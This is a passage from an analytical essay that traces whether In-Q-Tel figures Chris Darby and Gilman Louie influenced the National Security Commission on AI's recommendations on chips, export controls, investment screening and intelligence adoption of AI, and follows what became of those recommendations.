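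Louie wanted to protect only what was most vital, by giving universities better security tools and more information from the government. Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, had described at Darby's hearing how this could work. MIT keeps its campus open to all students. When a technology becomes an economic or security threat, MIT moves the work to Lincoln Laboratory, a separate site where US citizens with clearances continue it in secret. Zuber thought closing parts of the campus to some students would make them feel second-class and drive the best ones away. She added that 84 per cent of Chinese doctoral students were still in the United States five years after finishing, and that foreign students had not featured prominently in theft cases.

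Zuber's solution depends on somebody noticing the danger in time, because an idea that has been published cannot be made secret again. She accepted that "AI" was far too broad a category to classify. Her solution still seems better than closing the laboratories. Work, answering Moulton, proposed a complementary approach of concentrating export controls on a few chokepoints, such as the machines that make advanced chips, which are easier to withhold than an idea.

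Darby took a slightly harder line than Zuber on foreign researchers. He is an immigrant himself and agreed that the country should stay welcoming, but he wanted checks on where researchers came from and where their loyalties lay. He called this "trust but verify", which he said was a common phrase in the intelligence community.

Louie's description of China was too simple. The Wilson Center's *America Must Awaken from Complacency to Win the Tech Race* reports that China publishes even more open research than the United States, and that one study found it ahead in 37 of 44 crucial technologies by its share of the most highly cited papers. The comparison leaves out both countries' secret work. This evidence weakens his claim that openness is an American advantage, but it strengthens the case for keeping research open, because American scientists can read a great deal of Chinese work.

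### What they had said earlier

Showing that either man brought his views to the commission would require statements from before its first meeting on 11 March 2019. Darby's interview with Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, came out shortly after that meeting, on 23 April (Intelligence Matters, *In-Q-Tel President Chris Darby on Investment and Innovation in U.S. Intelligence*, 2019). The Office of Rep. Jim Himes (2020) dates Darby's nomination to January, about three months before the interview. But the interview appeared two weeks before his working group first met, so it is a fair guide to what he thought before that group's briefings on China.

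According to CBS News' *Intelligence Matters* (2019), Darby told Morell that China had a sophisticated global strategy and a huge advantage in labelled data, the examples many AI systems learn from. He also said that cheap satellites and other commercial technology were letting poorer countries acquire capabilities that once belonged to rich ones. His alarm about China and his interest in commercial technology therefore predate his 2020 testimony. The CBS account does not mention the commercialization gap or public money for chip factories, which are the more distinctive parts of that testimony.

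Concern about Chinese investors arose even earlier. By November 2017, American intelligence officials were worried that China was investing more than the US intelligence community in Silicon Valley's machine-learning start-ups (Tucker, 2017). Darby may well have shared this concern at In-Q-Tel, but many others held it too.

Less is on record from Louie. He had served on the earlier national commission on intelligence research, but no statement of his own from that work has been found, so the SWAP study is the closest substitute. Sinai cited the Defense Innovation Board's software recommendations in February 2020, so Louie had helped argue for buying software differently at least a year before he made the same argument to Congress.

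## How their arguments compare with the commission's recommendations

The commission's final report has sixteen chapters, plus detailed plans called Blueprints for Action for the departments and committees that would carry out its recommendations. Much of the report resembles what Darby or Louie argued, but many other people in Washington were making similar arguments about China and AI. A resemblance between a recommendation and one man's testimony is therefore weak evidence on its own that he influenced it. The evidence is stronger if the commission had assigned him to the subject, if he made the argument first, and if few others were making it.

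| Recommendation | Was either man assigned to it? | Had he said it first? | Who else pressed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House technology council and national strategy | Not on record | Darby asked for a strategy in February 2020 | Schmidt and Work |
| Domestic chip making, two generations ahead of China | Louie, and probably Darby | Darby asked for chip factories in February 2020 | Chip makers, senators |
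| Export controls on chip-making equipment | Both in 2019, Louie later | No earlier statement known | Matheny's group, Work |
| Wider foreign investment screening | Both in 2019, Louie later | No earlier statement known | Congress, from 2016 |
| More skilled immigration, closer vetting | Louie, for vetting | Darby, in February 2020 | Schmidt, the Trump administration |
| AI-ready by 2025 | Not on record | No | Schmidt, Work, the applications group |
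| Buying software as a continual process | Not on record | Louie, through a 2019 Pentagon study | Schmidt's advisory board, Sinai |
| Technology chief for the intelligence community | Not on record | No | The team on national security applications |
| AI throughout intelligence work | Not on record | No detailed earlier statement known | Intelligence officials, outside experts |

### In-Q-Tel in the text

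The commission's biographies of Darby and Louie mention In-Q-Tel, but the executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* does not. The chapter 11 plan in NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) doesn't mention the firm either, although a request on its behalf would fit best there. That plan is about speeding up AI innovation and covers start-ups, government purchasing and the path from laboratory to market.

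One of the commission's main proposals was a National Technology Foundation, a new agency whose annual budget would rise to $20 billion by fiscal year 2026. It would fund technology at "intermediate levels of technical maturity" and help successful projects reach the market, roughly the stage Darby called the commercialization gap. The proposal lists grants, contracts and prizes as the foundation's funding tools, but not buying stakes in companies, which is In-Q-Tel's main tool. The foundation's innovation unit would follow the model of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, where programme managers choose which proposals to fund.

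The foundation might even have competed with In-Q-Tel. A month before the commission's final report, The Washington Times (2021) reported on IQT Emerge, In-Q-Tel's own programme for bringing government research to market. The newspaper also put In-Q-Tel's public funding at about $495 million over the five years to 2018, far less than $20 billion a year. A commissioner who only wanted to protect In-Q-Tel's budget would probably have asked for something else.

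The commission's plan for regional technology clusters is closer to what Darby wanted. It proposed up to ten clusters, each with about $50 million a year at first. Companies, state and local governments or other agencies would have to at least match the federal money, and some of the total would "seed startups". The incentives included tax credits and loan guarantees, which Darby had suggested for quantum computing three months earlier. Both are standard tools of industrial policy, so the overlap is weak evidence of a connection.

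Two smaller proposals look much like In-Q-Tel's daily work. NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) proposed that the Pentagon's research chief bring the department's technology scouts together, and that the department publish research objectives so that companies knew what it needed. Louie endorsed both in his written answers to Congress in 2021. However, the scouting proposal came from the line of effort on national security applications, and the proposal to publish objectives came from the one on research. Langevin's list of Louie's assignments includes neither line of effort.

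The commission also credited some of its ideas to others. It wanted the Defense Department to quadruple its contracts with early-stage technology firms over five years, a target it took from a 2020 House Armed Services task force. It complained that the department made many small bets but failed to give larger contracts to the companies that succeeded. That problem would be familiar to people who had worked at In-Q-Tel, but also to Sinai, who had told Congress in 2020 that young companies often skip the federal market.

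### How the chip recommendation developed

The commission's concern with chips can be followed from 2019 to the final report, and both men worked on the subject at some point.

The chip industry was already lobbying when the commission started. In April 2019, a month after the commission's first meeting, the Semiconductor Industry Association published its own programme, *Winning the Future* (2019), which warned about heavy Chinese spending on semiconductors. According to I-Connect007's *Semiconductor Industry Calls for Bold Federal Policies*, its domestic proposals came under research, the workforce, and trade and intellectual property, with no separate heading for factory subsidies.

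In its November 2019 *Interim Report*, the commission judged that the United States had to keep its lead in AI hardware and that the government needed trusted access to the latest technology. Darby testified three months later, so his testimony didn't put chips on the commission's agenda, and he may have picked up some of his concern from the other members. Or he may have raised the subject himself in the private meetings of 2019, but their records are too heavily censored to tell.

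In March 2020, a month after Darby asked Congress for public money for chip factories, NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) gave "AI Hardware & 5G" its own heading. Louie discussed the proposals under that heading on a podcast in June. Work on the March memo was probably well under way before Darby spoke, since a month is very little time for fifteen people to adopt a new policy. The order of events is therefore consistent with Darby pushing the idea and Louie helping carry it forward, but doesn't establish it.

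The commission probably took its tax credit proposal from Congress. In June 2020 Senators John Cornyn, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the CHIPS for America Act, which would have refunded 40 per cent of what companies invested in chip factories and equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI* records that the commission's final proposal was also a 40 per cent refundable credit. Warner had chosen Darby for the commission, so the two may well have discussed chips, but no public record shows whether either persuaded the other.

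In October 2020, Schmidt and Work listed a resilient domestic chip industry among the eight key ideas behind the commission's new recommendations. The introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) made a broader case for public investment. It argued that even large technology companies could not match China's resources, so the United States needed a "hybrid approach" combining government and private efforts. Darby had reached a similar conclusion from the behaviour of venture capitalists.

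The final version was more ambitious. The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in the technology for making advanced chips, and to have several domestic sources of the most advanced ones. Besides the tax credit, it asked for at least $15 billion to subsidise factories.

Darby and the commission were addressing somewhat different problems. He worried about start-ups that could design a chip but had nowhere in the United States to make it, so he wanted shared facilities. The commission worried mainly about an interruption in the supply of advanced chips. A subsidised factory could meet that need even if it reserved nearly all its capacity for a few giant customers. Darby's three requests to Congress also did not include the two-generation target. He asked early for public money for factories, but the senators and a wider fear of depending on Taiwan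 influenced the final recommendation at least as much as he did.

### Keeping technology from China

Darby had asked for a national technology strategy, as had many others, but the call for a White House council came from Schmidt and Work in their October 2020 letter. In the final report, the Vice President would lead this Technology Competitiveness Council, which would write the strategy and oversee its execution. Darby wanted the private sector and the government to write the strategy jointly.

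Foreign investment screening is a better case for Louie. The commission explained the fault in the system in the chapter 14 plan of NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021):

- A 2018 law told the Commerce Department to list "emerging and foundational" technologies that needed export controls.
- CFIUS, the screening committee, could generally require foreigners to disclose minority investments only in companies whose technology was under export control.
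- By March 2021 Commerce had not listed a single technology under the law, so most disclosure in fields such as AI was still voluntary.

The commission wanted the Treasury to keep a list of "sensitive technologies" separate from the export control list. Investors from China, Russia and four other countries would have to disclose any stake in a company working on a listed technology, while trusted investors from allied countries would go through a faster process. The separate list would let the government learn about an investment without first putting export controls on a whole industry.

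Louie described almost this exact problem to Representative Johnson, including the missing list. He had also worked on the subject since 2019 and had seen it from a start-up's perspective. His assignment, experience and testimony agree more closely on this item than on any other. Still, he testified after the report came out, and the reform was well under way before he joined. Hanke (2021), a former aide to Cornyn, testified that in the autumn of 2016 the senator asked him to look for gaps in CFIUS, work that led to the 2018 investment law. A U.S. Senate committee was looking at Chinese investment in American chip companies in June 2019, while the competitiveness group was still holding its first meetings.

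The commission thought it pointless to restrict exports of AI algorithms, which were already widely available, and preferred to restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. China bought 29 per cent of the world's imports of such equipment between 2014 and 2018, but none of the largest or most sophisticated makers was Chinese. The commission wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to refuse almost all sales to China of the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The aim was to hold China back while subsidies helped American manufacturing advance.

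Matheny is a more likely source for these controls than Darby or Louie, the two In-Q-Tel figures. He had chaired the 2019 group that studied export controls, and he was running Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. NSCAI's *Chapter 14* cites the center's translation of a Chinese government strategy. Robert Work also argued for concentrating on chokepoints. Darby and Louie both favoured protecting American technology, but neither is known to have proposed these controls before the commission did.

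The visa recommendations combined Louie's welcome for foreign scientists with Darby's "trust but verify". The commission wanted to make it easier for skilled immigrants to come and stay, and to specially review researchers tied to foreign military or intelligence institutions. It noted that 85 to 90 per cent of Chinese doctoral graduates remained in the United States. The commission acknowledged in a footnote, however, that the vetting proposal was an update to a proclamation President Trump had issued in May 2020.

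### Getting the government to use AI

Schmidt and Work set the commission's main target for adoption, being AI-ready by 2025, in NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*. For the Defense Department, this meant having shared computing infrastructure, a workforce that understood digital technology, and faster buying and budgeting in place by that year. The applications group had called for adoption "at scale" in September 2019, without Darby or Louie present.

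Louie has a stronger claim to the argument about software buying. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Gilman Louie*, he was an expert to the Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020. He was also a named author of the board's software study, *Software Is Never Done*, published in May 2019. He repeated its argument two years later when he told Congress that software "never ends".

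But Schmidt, who chaired the board that carried out the study, could have brought the argument to the commission without Louie. McFarland, who worked with the staff on purchasing in 2019, was another possible source. The study shows that Louie held this view early, and it ties him to the idea more firmly than any record ties him to In-Q-Tel's other interests. However, the study was the work of a Pentagon advisory board and came long after he had left In-Q-Tel.

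Neither man has a known connection to the proposal for an intelligence community chief technology officer. In October 2020 the commission recommended giving the role to the science and technology director in the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. According to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Adopts Recommendations To Strengthen Roles Of DoD, Intelligence CTOs*, the commissioners approved the proposal along with dozens of other recommendations. The officer would set common technical standards and have a fund for promising AI projects that were nearly finished but had no agency budget to put them into use.

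That fund recalls the gap Darby described between research and a product, but it would help projects the government was already paying for, while Darby was talking about companies that couldn't find investors. The commission made the same recommendation for the Pentagon's research chief and blamed the budget process, which is a government problem rather than a failure of venture capital.

The commission also wanted the intelligence agencies to use AI in everything from collection to analysis. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists a goal of fully automating many intelligence tasks by 2030. Louie supported the wider use of AI in his 2021 testimony, and Darby's job was to help agencies adopt such technology. A task force at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, was also working on this and published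 *Intelligence Edge* (2021) two months before the commission's final report. It drew on an existing AI initiative in the intelligence director's office and consulted In-Q-Tel, among other organisations, so In-Q-Tel could contribute to the debate without having anybody on the commission.

### What happened to the recommendations

EPIC's *Playing Both Sides* notes that the commission boasted on Twitter about how quickly its recommendations affected legislation. The boast was partly justified, since the defence act for fiscal year 2021 created a task force to plan a shared national AI research resource, and the commission identified this as part of its own earlier recommendation. That recommendation fell under research, a subject that neither Darby nor Louie is known to have worked on.

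The same act authorised federal support for chip factories but did not fund it. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided the money, including $39 billion for manufacturing incentives, and a 25 per cent tax credit. The commission had helped make the case, but the law grew out of a bill that Cornyn and Warner introduced before the commission published its factory plan. Congress also put a new technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation instead of creating the separate agency that the commission wanted. The idea for the directorate had also been before Congress since the spring of 2020, in the Endless Frontier Act.

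The government has since gone beyond subsidising chip factories. A 2025 tax law raised the credit to 35 per cent, and that August the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel, mostly by converting grants into shares. The commission had warned in 2021 that Intel's manufacturing delays put American leadership at risk. Darby might not like the stake, since he preferred investing in start-ups to buying shares in Nokia or Ericsson, but he could see Intel differently.

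Export controls initially went further than the commission had proposed, but were later partly loosened. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of both chip-making equipment and advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands and Japan tightened their own equipment rules the next year. For chips, the commission had suggested only reporting requirements and a ban on uses such as mass surveillance. Matheny had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House before the new rules, so he had a more direct way to influence the policy than Darby or Louie. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department loosened its licensing policy the next month.

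Biden did not create the technology council. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a national strategy of a kind. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan also aims to remove regulation that the administration considers unnecessary.

Progress in the intelligence agencies has been slower. The CIA announced its own chief technology officer in 2021, according to the National Academies, but that post does not cover the rest of the intelligence community. The National Academies' *Improving the Intelligence Community's Leveraging of the Full Science and Technology Ecosystem* (2022) found that the agencies still struggled to adopt technology from outside. After the commission closed, Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari set up the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) to continue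 its work. SCSP's *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (January 2025) was still urging the agencies to "revolutionize" their approach in the year they were supposed to be AI-ready.

Intelligence agencies have shown some signs of progress. The Defense Intelligence Agency's AI chief, Major General Robert Kinney, said at SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit* that the agency had taken 40 days to complete its latest purchase under a flexible contracting method. He also said the intelligence community could no longer accept isolated projects that failed to scale, much the same complaint the applications group had made in 2019. In 2026 Defense One reported that the intelligence director's office was building a framework to speed up AI adoption.

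### America's Frontier Fund

Louie later went into the kind of investing he and Darby had defended. He is chief executive and co-founder of America's Frontier Fund, which George Mason University's *Gilman Louie* describes as a non-profit fund that invests in "foundational technologies critical to U.S. national security". His co-founder, Jordan Blashek, came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic venture.

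The fund's critics saw a conflict of interest. The Tech Transparency Project said in *Working the Refs* that the fund appeared to be modelled on In-Q-Tel and could let Schmidt steer public money towards his own investments. Its parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability, made the same charge in *Eric Schmidt’s Hidden Influence Over US Defense Spending* (2022), which called the fund a public-private investment vehicle. Both mainly attacked Schmidt, but the concern extends to Louie because he had voted for a report recommending more public investment in strategic technology and then led a fund that might receive some of it.

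The fund became public more than a year after the commission's final vote, so its existence doesn't show that Louie had it in mind when he voted. No reply from him to this criticism has turned up. A Newsio article, based on CNBC's reporting about a different Schmidt investment, said there was no indication that Schmidt had broken ethics rules as chairman, and that Congress had designed the commission to draw on people from industry.

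The Intercept's *White House-Linked Venture Capital Fund Boasts China War Would Be Great* (2023) further objected that a representative of the fund had said a "kinetic event" in the Pacific, meaning a war, would be very good for its business. By then, Louie was advising the President on intelligence and the State Department on foreign policy.
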